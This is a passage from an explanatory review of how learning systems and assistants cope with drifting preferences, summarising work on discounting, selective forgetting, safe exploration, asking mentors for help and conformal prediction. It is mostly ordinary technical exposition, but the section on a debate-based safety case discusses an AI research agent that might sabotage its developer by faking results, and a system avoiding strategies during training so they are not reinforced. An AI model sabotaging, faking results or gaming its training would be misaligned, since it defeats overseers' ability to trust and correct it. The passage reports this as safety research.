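Son and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on datasets that simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, the preferences switched abruptly from those of one scoring model to those of another. When most preferences reversed and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods without discounting. In a second dataset, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and NS-DPO scored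 above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the date into the prompt hardly helped. With no drift, NS-DPO matched DPO.

For one dataset, however, Son and colleagues calculated *γ* from the date of the change, using a formula that reduces the weight of all earlier data to about 1% or less. Developers rarely know when opinions changed. NS-DPO also learns only once, from a stored dataset, so these results don't show how quickly an assistant would adapt during use.

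### Forgetting only what has changed

A learner that uses windows, discounts or restarts forgets everything at the same rate. But a person who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. PEARL, the learner that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested alongside an oracle, is designed to forget only the part of what it learned that is now wrong.

PEARL describes each combination of user and answer by a vector *g* of 128 numbers, which a small neural network produces. It also keeps a matrix *M* that records how uncertain it still is in each direction of this 128-dimensional space. Its uncertainty about an answer is σ = √(*g*ᵀ*Mg*). In an ordinary learner of this type, σ can only shrink as data accumulate, so a stale belief stays confident. PEARL can make it grow again:

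1. It picks the answer with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus, 4 × *ε* × σ, where *ε* is a running average of its recent errors for this user.
2. After seeing the rating, it reduces its uncertainty in the direction *g*, as usual.
3. If the error was larger than *ε*, it adds 0.01 × error² × *gg*ᵀ to *M*. This raises uncertainty in the direction of the mistake and nowhere else. A cap stops uncertainty from exceeding its starting level.
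4. It updates *ε* to 0.3 × old value + 0.7 × latest error.

Suppose *ε* is 0.10 for some user and PEARL's prediction of a rating is off by 0.60. Step 3 applies and raises *ε* to 0.45, so PEARL immediately explores more for this user, without changing how much it explores for others. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if preferences shift in five of the 128 directions, uniform forgetting has to add about 25 times as much uncertainty in total as selective forgetting to have the same effect in those five.

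The table shows average ratings after ten passes through the data, when half of the users had inverted their ratings.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL, but adding uncertainty after every round | 0.637 |
| Restarts when average error is high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without step 3 | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 per round | 0.614 |
| Discount of 0.99 per round | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 | 0.560 |
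| Random choice | 0.542 |

The sliding window looks worse than it should because that learner had no information about individual users. PEARL scored 0.612 without user information, so a fairer estimate of PEARL's lead over the window is five points instead of eight. The experiment also doesn't quite test the idea behind the method. Only some users changed, but those who did inverted all their ratings, so nobody changed their mind about length, for example, while still caring about accuracy.

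The results were less favourable when drift was gradual. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy moved the ratings of 75% of users towards their opposites over three passes, then kept them fixed.

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 3 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.641 |
| PEARL without step 3 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.639 |
| Greedy learner | 0.664 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.605 |

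While preferences were changing, the greedy learner, which never explores, did best. PEARL overtook it only after preferences settled. By the tenth pass, PEARL led the greedy learner by 3.6 points but led the version without selective forgetting by only 0.2, so nearly all of its final benefit came from exploring more for users it predicted badly. Each pass repeated the same requests, whereas a real assistant wouldn't get to repeat a conversation ten times.

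### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Forgetting helps only if the new evidence moves the learner in the right direction. Many robots keep a single best guess of what a person wants and shift it a little after each correction. Mehta, Meng and colleagues, in *StROL*, worked out in 2023 when such a shift helps. If *e* is the vector from the robot's estimate to the true preferences, and *s* is the change the robot makes to its estimate, the error shrinks only if:

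|*s*|² < 2 *e* · *s*

With a single preference, a correction reduces the error only if it changes the estimate in the right direction and by less than twice the error. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to keep 30 cm away from a pitcher, and the robot's estimate is 20 cm. A push that raises the estimate by 15 cm reduces the error from 10 to 5 cm, but one that raises it by 25 cm increases the error to 15 cm. If the estimate had already been 28 cm, even a 5 cm increase would have made it worse. Whether a push helps therefore depends on the starting estimate, and a person who habitually pushes too hard can keep the estimate swinging from one side of the right distance to the other.

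Mehta and colleagues use the term "basin of attraction" for the set of human inputs that bring the robot's estimate closer to the person's true preferences. Their method enlarges this basin by adding a correction term to the robot's learning rule. A neural network learns the term in advance from simulated people with likely preferences and noisy pushes. In simulated driving and with a simulated robot arm, the new rule beat the alternatives when people behaved roughly as the designers had expected. When people had unexpected preferences, it did about as well as existing methods. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, participants spent less time correcting the robot than with two earlier methods, and it ended up behaving better. With the earlier methods, some participants made many corrections to little effect, and others gave up early.

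A larger basin has a drawback when users change, because the correction term draws the estimate towards the range of preferences that the designers thought likely. Mehta and colleagues warn that if the term is too strong, people cannot teach the robot anything outside that range. If the designers based the range on last year's residents, the method could make this year's residents harder to learn from. They report results only for people whose preferences stayed the same during a task, and the robot started afresh each time.

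### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network can also become worse at learning in general. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear model achieves. The networks had lost plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, since the tasks did not get harder. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random values preserved plasticity.

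Loss of plasticity and stale data can look the same because both make an experienced learner adapt slowly. One can distinguish them by training the old network and a new one on the new data alone. The old network should catch up if the old data were the problem. If it still learns less than the new one, it has lost plasticity.

In PEARL's experiments, when half of the users inverted their ratings, a greedy learner pretrained on 25% of the data ended at 0.634, while one pretrained on 75% ended at 0.592. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy attribute the lower result to stronger wrong beliefs at the start. They ran no comparison with a fresh network, so the experiment can't show whether a loss of plasticity also contributed.

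Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) come closer to separating the effect of old data from damage to the ability to learn. In *Alignment by Socialization*, they first trained small networks to put finishing a task before a rule of conduct, and then trained them to follow the rule. A network that learned only from the newest observation broke the rule less than 10% of the time after about 30 further rounds. A network that kept practising on its whole history still broke it about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds. The first network's quick relearning shows that the earlier training had not destroyed the ability to learn, so the second network was slow because of the old data it kept.

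No published experiment appears to have shown loss of plasticity in an assistant whose users change. Some designs rule it out. PAHF updates only its notes, which can become outdated, and leaves its language model unchanged, so the network can't lose plasticity. The risk is greater for assistants that keep retraining the same network for months.

### Forgetting can erase safety lessons

Everything that helps a learner drop an outdated belief can also make it drop a lesson that still matters. Brennan and colleagues' main model makes this precise. An agent repeatedly faces a choice between completing its task and following a rule, in a situation where people never want it to break the rule. It first has *m* experiences with people, who reward it for following the rule. Then it has *n* experiences in a sandbox, here a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. If it gives every experience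 equal weight and starts with no preference either way, it breaks the rule with probability:

(1 + *n*) / (2 + *m* + *n*)

After 100 lessons from people, this probability is about 1%, and it takes 100 sandbox rounds to raise it to 50%. A learner with a fading memory moves its probability 10% of the way towards the rewarded behaviour after each round.

| Memory | Lessons from people | Sandbox rounds until it breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
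|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades by 10% per round | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades by 10% per round | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With a fading memory, the reversal happens within seven rounds, however much teaching came before. A full memory protects much better against reversal than against a first violation, which comes early even after 1,000 lessons. If 100 copies of the agent run at once, the 37 rounds in the table fall to about 4.

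The small networks behaved similarly. Brennan and colleagues gave each network about 139 lessons per situation and then put it in the sandbox. Networks that learned only from the newest observation broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox rounds per situation. A network that kept training on its full history broke it 12% of the time after 21 rounds per situation.

These are toy networks with two numbers as input, and Brennan and colleagues have proposed but not yet run the same test on a language model. Their agent also can't ask anyone what to do. They say recent experience should count for more when the rewards themselves change, so a long memory isn't always better. Their result is a reason to be careful about what an assistant forgets, which the studies of discounting don't address. For example, in one of Son and colleagues' datasets, the labels moved from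 rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, so discounting old labels made the model safer. If the labels had moved the other way, the same weighting would have discarded the safety labels.

A learner that keeps only recent evidence forgets rare dangers most easily. If one meal in 200 causes a severe reaction, a window of 50 meals contains no such reaction 78% of the time. A care home could therefore let its robot forget tastes quickly but keep a separate, lasting record of harm. Brennan and colleagues examine something similar by giving the learner a strong initial belief in the rule, worth 10,000 lessons. After 100 real lessons, reversing the behaviour then takes about 10,100 sandbox rounds instead of 100, and a first violation becomes likely after about 119 instead of 12. But if the rule is wrong, or stops being right when the residents change, the same 10,000 imaginary lessons make the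 learner slower to discover this.

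## When caution or an irreversible mistake prevents relearning

Suppose a robot hands over every request instead of serving the user, because 40% of its users once had an allergy. It learns only by serving, so it won't detect a fall in that share to 5%. It could check by serving a few users again, but if the share hasn't fallen, many of them will have an allergic reaction.

### What a test would cost

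Suppose the robot handles a random 25 of the next 500 requests (5%) as probes, and carers handle the rest.

| | Share has fallen to 5% | Share is still 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations among the 25 probes | about 1 | 10 |
| Expected cost of serving these users | 12.5 | 100 |
| Cost of handing them over instead | 25 | 25 |
| Extra cost of the test | −12.5 | 75 |

If the share has fallen, there is an 87% chance that fewer than three of the 25 users react. If it is still 40%, the chance is about 1 in 2,300. The robot can therefore stop the test at the third reaction. With a share of 40%, it then serves only seven or eight people on average, and three react instead of the ten expected among all 25. However, if the share has fallen, the robot has a 13% chance of wrongly giving up.

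Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely a fall is and how long the robot will keep working. If the home estimates a 10% chance of a fall, the full test is worthwhile only if the robot works for at least 1,325 more rounds and draws the right conclusion. Stopping at the third reaction reduces this to about 440 rounds. Both figures assume a penalty of 10 per violation. If the penalty is above 20, handing over is right even when the chance of a fall is 5%, so there is no reason to test.

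This calculation doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Probing saves carers time, but the residents who react to a probe get nothing in return. One test also isn't enough if users can change again. A robot that keeps probing 5% of requests while 40% of users have an allergy causes 20 violations per 1,000 rounds for as long as it operates.

### Evidence that has to arrive before the risk

In some systems, a learner can collect the evidence it needs without endangering anyone. Saligrama works out when this can be done by a learner that must be safe in every environment that seemed possible at the start. The central idea is commitment, which means taking an action that would leave the learner no safe way to continue if some other environment turned out to be the real one. Only evidence from before that action can justify it, because whatever the action reveals comes too late.

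In one of the examples, the gap to the oracle closes. A car repeatedly drives towards a wall from a distance *D*, brakes fully, and then returns to the start. A higher entry speed earns more reward, but nobody has told the software the braking efficiency *θ*. If it assumes an efficiency of *q*, it enters at a speed of √(2*Dq*), and the car stops after:

stopping distance = *D* × *q* / *θ*

The car stops in time as long as *q* is no higher than *θ*. The software starts with *q* at the lowest plausible value. Each safe run gives it a new measurement of *θ*, so it can raise *q* to its current estimate minus a safety margin, which shrinks as it collects more measurements. Regret then grows at most in proportion to √(*T* log *T*), so the average gap to the oracle approaches zero.

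The margin is essential because without it, the software would overestimate the brakes half of the time. More data would make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. Without the margin, the car has an 82% chance of going too far at least once by its 11th run.

In another example, the gap can't close. A device earns a reward of *u* for a command of strength *u*, between 0 and 1. Each command may also use up a limited margin, such as the heat the device can still tolerate:

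new margin = old margin − *θu*²

A healthy device has *θ* = 0 and can run at full strength indefinitely. A worn one has *θ* = 1 and, with a starting margin of 2, fails once the squares of its commands add up to more than 2. The learner receives a noisy reading of *θu* after each command *u*. Until the learner has ruled out wear, it must stay within the worn device's limit.

The evidence also depends on the sum of *u*², so each weak command uses up little margin but reveals correspondingly little. With noise of standard deviation 1, the learner can collect at most 1 nat of evidence, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Over 1,000 rounds, Saligrama allows a violation with a probability of at most one in a million. Ruling out wear to that standard takes about 13.8 nats. Waiting doesn't help, because more rounds increase the evidence required but not the evidence available.

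On a healthy device, the oracle earns 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. A learner that stays within the worn device's limit earns at most 45. Saligrama's bound implies that every safe learner falls at least 175 short of the oracle.

A different device can change this, though a better learning rule can't. If the margin recovers by 0.1 per round, the learner can reach 13.8 nats after about 256 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining margin directly also works. After one small command, a worn device has slightly less margin left than a healthy one, and the learner can keep measuring that difference without further risk. In the care home, an allergy test that needs no meal would have the same advantage.

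Limited evidence can also be partly useful. In a third example, a learner has 36 safe rounds to find which of eight components is faulty. It usually can't identify the component, but it can narrow the list of suspects to 3.6 on average and protect only those. This recovers 27.6% of the gap between suspecting all eight and knowing which one is faulty. The faulty component stayed on the list in all 100,000 simulated runs.

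If the care home allows no reactions at all, the meal robot is in a harder position than the worn device, because it must commit to its first meal without any evidence. The probing plan avoids this problem only by accepting some violations. Saligrama points out that the theorem does not cover a budget for the total number of violations, and other work on simple bandit problems has found that such a budget can allow the exploration that a strict guarantee forbids. The home therefore has to choose between a guarantee for each resident and a learner that can discover when its caution is out of date.

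The car and the device also stay the same throughout. If the brakes wore out, old measurements would lead the software to enter too fast, and its safety margin would shrink as those measurements accumulated.

### A rule for when not to learn

The cost table limits the harm from any one meal to 10. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes this limit. In each round, the learner sees an input and either commits (follows a ready-made policy) or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and teaches the learner nothing, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A single mistake that loses *T*, the number of rounds, cancels everything the learner could have gained in the whole run.

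The learner has a guarantee that the ready-made policy works on the most familiar input and that the reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs. The policy therefore can't be disastrous on an input very close to a familiar one.

Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results. The first shows why caution is necessary. Suppose committing earns 1 − *L* × distance, and very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms fail in this setting because they begin by trying every option once.

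The second result shows that caution can't guarantee low regret. Suppose every input lies at distance *T*, the number of rounds. Committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − *LT* in another, and the learner can't tell which world it is in until it commits. With *L* = 1 and 1,000 rounds, a single attempt loses 999 in the bad world and never trying forgoes 1,000 in the good one, so no learner can keep its regret low in both.

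Their algorithm works between these extremes:

1. It draws a trusted region around the most familiar input, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of *T*. For 1,000 rounds, the radius is 6.9.
2. It always abstains outside the region.
3. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm, even after generous allowances for chance and for variation within the cube. From then on it abstains in that cube.

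If *n* numbers describe each input, and we ignore constants, the expected regret is at most of order:

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) (log *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × (share of inputs outside the region)

Liaw and Plaut call the second term the price of caution. If, for example, 1/*r* of inputs lie further away than *r*, the learner abstains on about 145 of 1,000 inputs, or about 72,000 of a million, including any it could have handled well. The first term is also large. A learner that always abstains loses at most *T*, and even with *n* = 1 the first term drops below *T* only after about 25 million rounds.

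The rule makes the robot cautious with unfamiliar inputs but bold with familiar ones. Residents with an undisclosed allergy look like everyone else, so the robot would put them in the trusted region and serve them until it had proof of harm. After that it would never serve that group again. If the allergic share then fell, the robot would be stuck, like the one that hands over every request. The regret bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a fixed input distribution and a fixed reward for each input. Liaw and Plaut leave drift to future work.

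They also acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable. A long enough run can make up for any finite loss, but not for a death.

### Asking someone who knows

A learner that can ask for help doesn't have to find out by trying. In the work by Plaut and colleagues on avoiding catastrophe, a mentor shows the learner the right action whenever it asks. The payoff for each round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe. The learner never sees these payoffs, and they multiply:

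regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout − learner's chance

A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds, because the chances multiply. The learner therefore needs its total regret to approach zero, whereas most of the learners discussed so far aim only for low average regret.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner questions even a perfect mentor in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its regret can approach 1, in which case catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor would have avoided it. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others. The learner can't ask about most sections, so it has to guess in those.

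Two assumptions make it possible to avoid this problem. The first, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones. Using the mentor's action for situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor follows one fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

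The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low by running a version of Hedge on the mentor's possible policies, occasionally asking the mentor at random to keep the weights accurate. It keeps each mistake small by also asking whenever Hedge proposes an action the mentor has never shown it in a similar situation.

The total regret then shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), while the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). Here *n* is again how many numbers describe a situation. The table gives both for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

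| Numbers describing a situation | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

The share of rounds in which the learner asks a question eventually falls to zero. But when ten numbers describe each situation, the learner still asks in 72% of a million rounds, and the bound on its regret is not very informative. Real situations usually take many more than ten numbers to describe.

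The guarantee allows situations to change over time, even in response to what the learner has done, provided the mentor's policy is still learnable and the mentor's answer for a given situation stays the same. If new residents look different from the old ones, the robot will find them unfamiliar and ask the mentor. But if a resident has developed an allergy and looks the same as before, the robot will rely on the mentor's old answer.

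The meal robot's carers aren't mentors of this kind, because they tell it nothing. If they reported whether the user had an allergy, 25 hand-overs would provide as much evidence as 25 probes, with no violations.

An assistant must be useful as well as avoid catastrophe, which a robot may manage by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to learners that must also earn a high reward in environments where some actions have permanent effects. In its example, a learner without help can only guess between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where reward is low forever.

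Some definitions of regret compare the learner with an oracle that does the best still possible from wherever the learner has ended up. By that standard, a learner in Hell does perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead start the learner and the mentor in the same place and compare the results of each following its own actions. Under similar assumptions, they prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than *T*, although the learner never gets a second chance. The exponent of *T* in the regret bound is (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2), so the bound is nearly proportional to *T* when situations are complex.

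*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses its uncertainty about its environment to decide when to give control back to a mentor. Its regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than *T*. The agent's own policy also won't trigger any given event with a simple enough description before a mentor has triggered it. However, the agent uses a universal prior, a starting belief that covers every computable environment, and the paper leaves finding a version that a computer could run to future work.

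### When the danger moves slowly

If nobody can be asked, a learner can still stay safe under drift as long as it knows how fast the danger can move. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that a learner can then avoid violations in every single round, not merely on average. Their safety limit in round *t* is a function *g*ₜ, and action *x* is safe if *g*ₜ(*x*) ≤ 0. The learner sees this function only after it has acted. "Slowly" means that the function's value changes by at most a known amount *δ* from one round to the next, for every possible action:

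maxₓ |*g*ₜ(*x*) − *g*ₜ₋₁(*x*)| ≤ *δ*

The learner picks an action that would have been safe in the previous round with *δ* to spare. Even if the limit has moved as far as it can in the wrong direction, the action is still safe:

*g*ₜ(*x*ₜ) ≤ *g*ₜ₋₁(*x*ₜ) + *δ* ≤ 0

The learner also needs a safe action to start with, and every round must offer some action that is safe by a fixed margin.

In the care home, *x* could be the probability that the robot serves a request, with risk limited to 2% per round, so that *g*ₜ(*x*) = *p*ₜ*x* − 0.02. If the allergic share *p*ₜ rises evenly from 5% to 40% in 500 steps, *δ* is 0.0007. At a share of 5%, the robot may then serve with a probability of 38.6% instead of 40%. If the share can jump from 5% to 40% in one step, *δ* is 0.35 and no action passes the test, not even handing over every request, which would be perfectly safe. Hamoud and colleagues accept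 that a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee.

"Zero violations" here means the risk never exceeds 2%, so some residents will still react. The robot would also need to learn after each round what share of residents is currently allergic, but it sees at most one person's reaction. As with the earlier bound on violations, the share can change slowly even when a single resident changes suddenly.

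For a standard class of losses (strongly convex ones, whose curves bend upwards everywhere), the dynamic regret is at most of order:

√((*V*f + *V*g) *T*)

Here *V*f is the total variation of the losses and *V*g is that of the safety limit, which is at most *δT*. If *δ* is 0.001 and the losses don't change, the formula gives about 32 for 1,000 rounds and 32,000 for a million. The average stays at about 0.03 per round however long the run is. For average regret to shrink towards zero, the safety limit has to move ever more slowly as the run gets longer, which is a stricter condition than safety requires.

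Hamoud and colleagues also give a faster algorithm, which penalizes actions for coming near the limit. The penalty rises in large steps when an action comes within *δ* of the limit and falls in small steps when the action leaves more room. The step sizes must differ because a penalty that rises too little or falls too much can let the next action cross the limit.

### Settings where a few errors are too many

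Christiano proposed handling drift by continuing to train the system and accepting some errors in the meantime. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper is about an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. Training continues while the agent is in use, so if new tasks make it less honest, the same rewards should correct it.

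This works only in low-stakes settings. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake, where *ρ* is the most harm any single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions between one round of training and the next. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall over *T* decisions is then at most of order *ρk*√*T*.

Suppose the care home retrains its robot after every 100 meals. If the worst outcome is a meal that somebody dislikes, and the home counts that as a tenth of a hand-over, *ρk* is 10. An allergic reaction is 9 units worse than a hand-over, so if one is possible, *ρk* is 900, almost as bad as handing over every request for 1,000 rounds. The home could retrain more often, but if a single meal can kill someone, even retraining after every meal could come too late to prevent a death.

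Buhl and colleagues try to make their own setting low-stakes by limiting what the agent can do. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, in sessions of, say, 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre and checks the paper in several further debates. They assume that every error left after training is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent could manage in one session. As an invented example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate makes about ten errors, so it is very unlikely to succeed if sabotage requires 100 bad actions, but almost certain to have the chance if sabotage requires only one.

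In a high-stakes setting, two parts of the argument fail. A low error rate no longer prevents unacceptable harm, and further training can't be relied on to keep the error rate low, because the damage may come first. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. Even for low-stakes settings, they don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to ensure that a system isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

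For high-stakes settings, they suggest applying the debates to the agent's proposed actions before it carries any of them out. An error that the judge catches then leads to a rejected proposal instead of an accident. They think this might keep the error rate from drifting but would only partly solve the problem of rare, severe errors, since a harmful proposal still goes through if the judge can't recognise the harm. Similarly, a carer who approved each meal in advance could still approve one that triggered an allergy the resident had never mentioned.

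## Detecting change and asking for help

A carer who approved every meal in advance would catch many mistakes, but the robot would save hardly any work. An assistant that asks only sometimes has to choose the right moments. Many systems ask when they are unsure, which fails after drift because the assistant is still sure of a belief that is now wrong. Newer methods use other evidence that a belief is out of date, such as a run of surprising answers or the results of random checks on recent decisions.

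### An interval that widens after mistakes

Online conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a model's predictions and adjusts the margin as the true answers arrive. Suppose a robot predicts how far from the edge of the table a resident wants a cup. Its prediction interval runs from *q* below the prediction to *q* above it. If the resident's choice falls outside the interval, the robot records a miss and sets err to 1. Otherwise err is 0. Then it updates the margin:

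new *q* = old *q* + *γ* × (err − *α*)

Here *α* is the share of misses the designer will accept, and *γ* is the step size. With *α* = 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one answer in ten falls outside the interval.

In the next table, the robot always predicts 30 cm, *γ* is 2 cm and *q* starts at 4 cm. After the first round, the resident's preference changes to 40 cm.

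| Round | Interval | Resident's choice | Result | New *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–34 cm | 31 cm | Hit | 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 cm |
| 2 | 26.2–33.8 cm | 40 cm | Miss | 3.8 + 1.8 = 5.6 cm |
| 3 | 24.4–35.6 cm | 40 cm | Miss | 5.6 + 1.8 = 7.4 cm |

If the robot asks for help whenever *q* is above 7 cm, it asks after two misses. The update changes only the width, so the robot still predicts 30 cm until it retrains. If it never retrained, two more misses would widen *q* to 11 cm. The interval would then include 40 cm, and the robot would go back to missing about once in ten rounds, even though its prediction would still be 10 cm off.

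### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The method guarantees that the long-run share of misses approaches *α*, whatever the sequence of answers, even if it drifts. With a constant step size and a largest possible error of *B*, the bound over *T* rounds is:

|share of misses − *α*| ≤ (*B* + *γ*) / (*γT*)

If the cup can be at most 50 cm from the prediction, the right-hand side is 26/*T*, so the robot misses between 74 and 126 times over 1,000 rounds.

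But the misses can all happen in a row. If *q* is close to zero and the resident suddenly wants the cup 50 cm away, the robot misses 28 times in a row before the interval is wide enough, and it still meets the guarantee. With *γ* = 10 cm, it misses only six times in a row, but every chance miss widens the interval by 9 cm and takes nine hits to undo, so the robot asks more needless questions. A short memory causes the same problem with false alarms.

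Under the guarantee, a miss by 1 cm also counts the same as a miss by 40 cm, and a misplaced cup the same as a scald. To limit harm just after a change, a designer needs a separate restriction on what the robot may do while its interval adjusts.

### Feedback that arrives only sometimes

The update needs the right answer in every round, but people comment on only some of what a robot does. Zhao and colleagues therefore developed a correction for their method, ConformalDAgger. If the answer arrives with a known probability *p*, the robot leaves *q* alone in rounds without an answer and takes a larger step in the others:

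new *q* = old *q* + (*γ*/*p*) × (err − *α*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *γ* = 2 cm, a reported miss widens the interval by 9 cm and a reported hit narrows it by 1 cm. The average movement per round is the same as with full feedback. In the cup example, the bound becomes 30/*T* instead of 26/*T*. This bound can hold only on average over which rounds get an answer, because the interval never moves if nobody answers.

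The correction also relies on people being equally likely to respond whether the robot was right or wrong. Suppose users confirm 20% of good predictions but correct only 5% of bad ones, while the robot assumes a 20% response rate for both. The interval then settles at a miss rate of 31%, which the robot estimates as 10%. If users instead correct every bad prediction and confirm only 10% of good ones, the true miss rate falls to about 1%, so the interval is much wider than necessary and the robot asks for help too often.

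### When ConformalDAgger asks

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is an older method in which a robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for situations the robot gets into, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. ConformalDAgger uses the size of the prediction interval, *u*, to decide when to request the expert's action. In simulation, the probability of a request is:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−100(*u* − 0.06)))

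The probability of asking for help is 12% for an interval of size 0.04, 50% for 0.06 and 88% for 0.08. The real robot used a hard threshold instead and asked only if the interval was larger than 0.07.

When the interval is narrow, the robot asks few questions, and without answers the interval can't widen, so a stale belief stays in place. This loop doesn't occur in the tests because the expert also intervenes unasked in 20% of time steps, and these interventions supply most of the first evidence of a change. A robot with a hard threshold and users who never intervene would not detect the change.

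The main alternative, EnsembleDAgger, trains several networks. It asks the expert for help when their predictions disagree and a separate classifier predicts that the robot will act differently from the expert. But networks trained on the same old data can all give the same outdated answer.

### A goal that moves

In the simulated test, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a particular spot. It then had 15 episodes of two attempts each and retrained after every episode. It kept only the latest 300 data points, a sliding window. From episode 5, the expert wanted the cup in a different spot. Zhao and colleagues ran everything with only five random seeds.

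| | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Human input in episode 5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Highest miss rate | 40% | 100% |
| Final miss rate | 20% | 40% |

Before the change, the expert supplied about 20% of ConformalDAgger's actions, which is roughly the rate of unprompted interventions. After retraining, the extra help in episode 5 brought the robot's actions and paths closer to the expert's than EnsembleDAgger did. LazyDAgger, which leaves the human in control until the robot's action is very close to the human's, needed more interventions than ConformalDAgger.

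The miss rates are weaker evidence. The final 20% is twice the 10% that Zhao and colleagues aimed for in their other experiments. EnsembleDAgger doesn't produce prediction intervals, so Zhao and colleagues constructed them using three times the standard deviation of three networks' predictions. If the networks were all wrong in the same way, the intervals would be very narrow and the miss rate would be near 100%.

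ConformalDAgger's advantage was less clear when the goal moved in three smaller steps, in episodes 5, 8 and 11. It requested about as much help as EnsembleDAgger after the first and last moves and more after the middle one. EnsembleDAgger still missed more often and on average adapted more slowly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that ConformalDAgger did better because it asked for help reliably in every run.

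When nothing changed, human input stayed near 20% for all methods, so ConformalDAgger's faster adaptation did not require constant questions. It had no clear advantage over EnsembleDAgger when the robot's starting position changed but the goal stayed the same. This fits the explanation above, since a new starting position gives the networks unfamiliar inputs, on which they may disagree, while a new goal does not change the inputs.

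Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A person gave 50 demonstrations with a straight wipe and later switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for help much more often after the switch, for up to about 35 time steps of human control in total. After retraining, its wipes showed a clearer zigzag than those of EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, a related method. LazyDAgger asked in a similar pattern but not in every episode, so it collected too little data to learn the new motion. Zhao and colleagues judged the zigzags by eye, and they controlled how often the person stepped in by having the interface prompt the person at random 20% of the time.

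In both tests, the human answers every request. A carer who is busy with another resident cannot always answer, and a change that affects many residents at once would produce the most requests when carers are busiest.

### Cheap and costly responses to an alarm

Even a reliable alarm leaves somebody to decide what to do about it. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, automate this decision. They tested their controller on image classifiers and one stream of product reviews, so the results don't involve assistants or changing preferences. It can choose between seven responses:

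| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Request correct answers for recent cases | 0.05 per answer |
| Adjust how confident the model's outputs are | 0.2 |
| Hand over selected cases to a fallback, such as a human | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent inputs without correct answers | 1 |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |

One retraining thus costs as much as 240 answers, or 40 steps of handing cases over.

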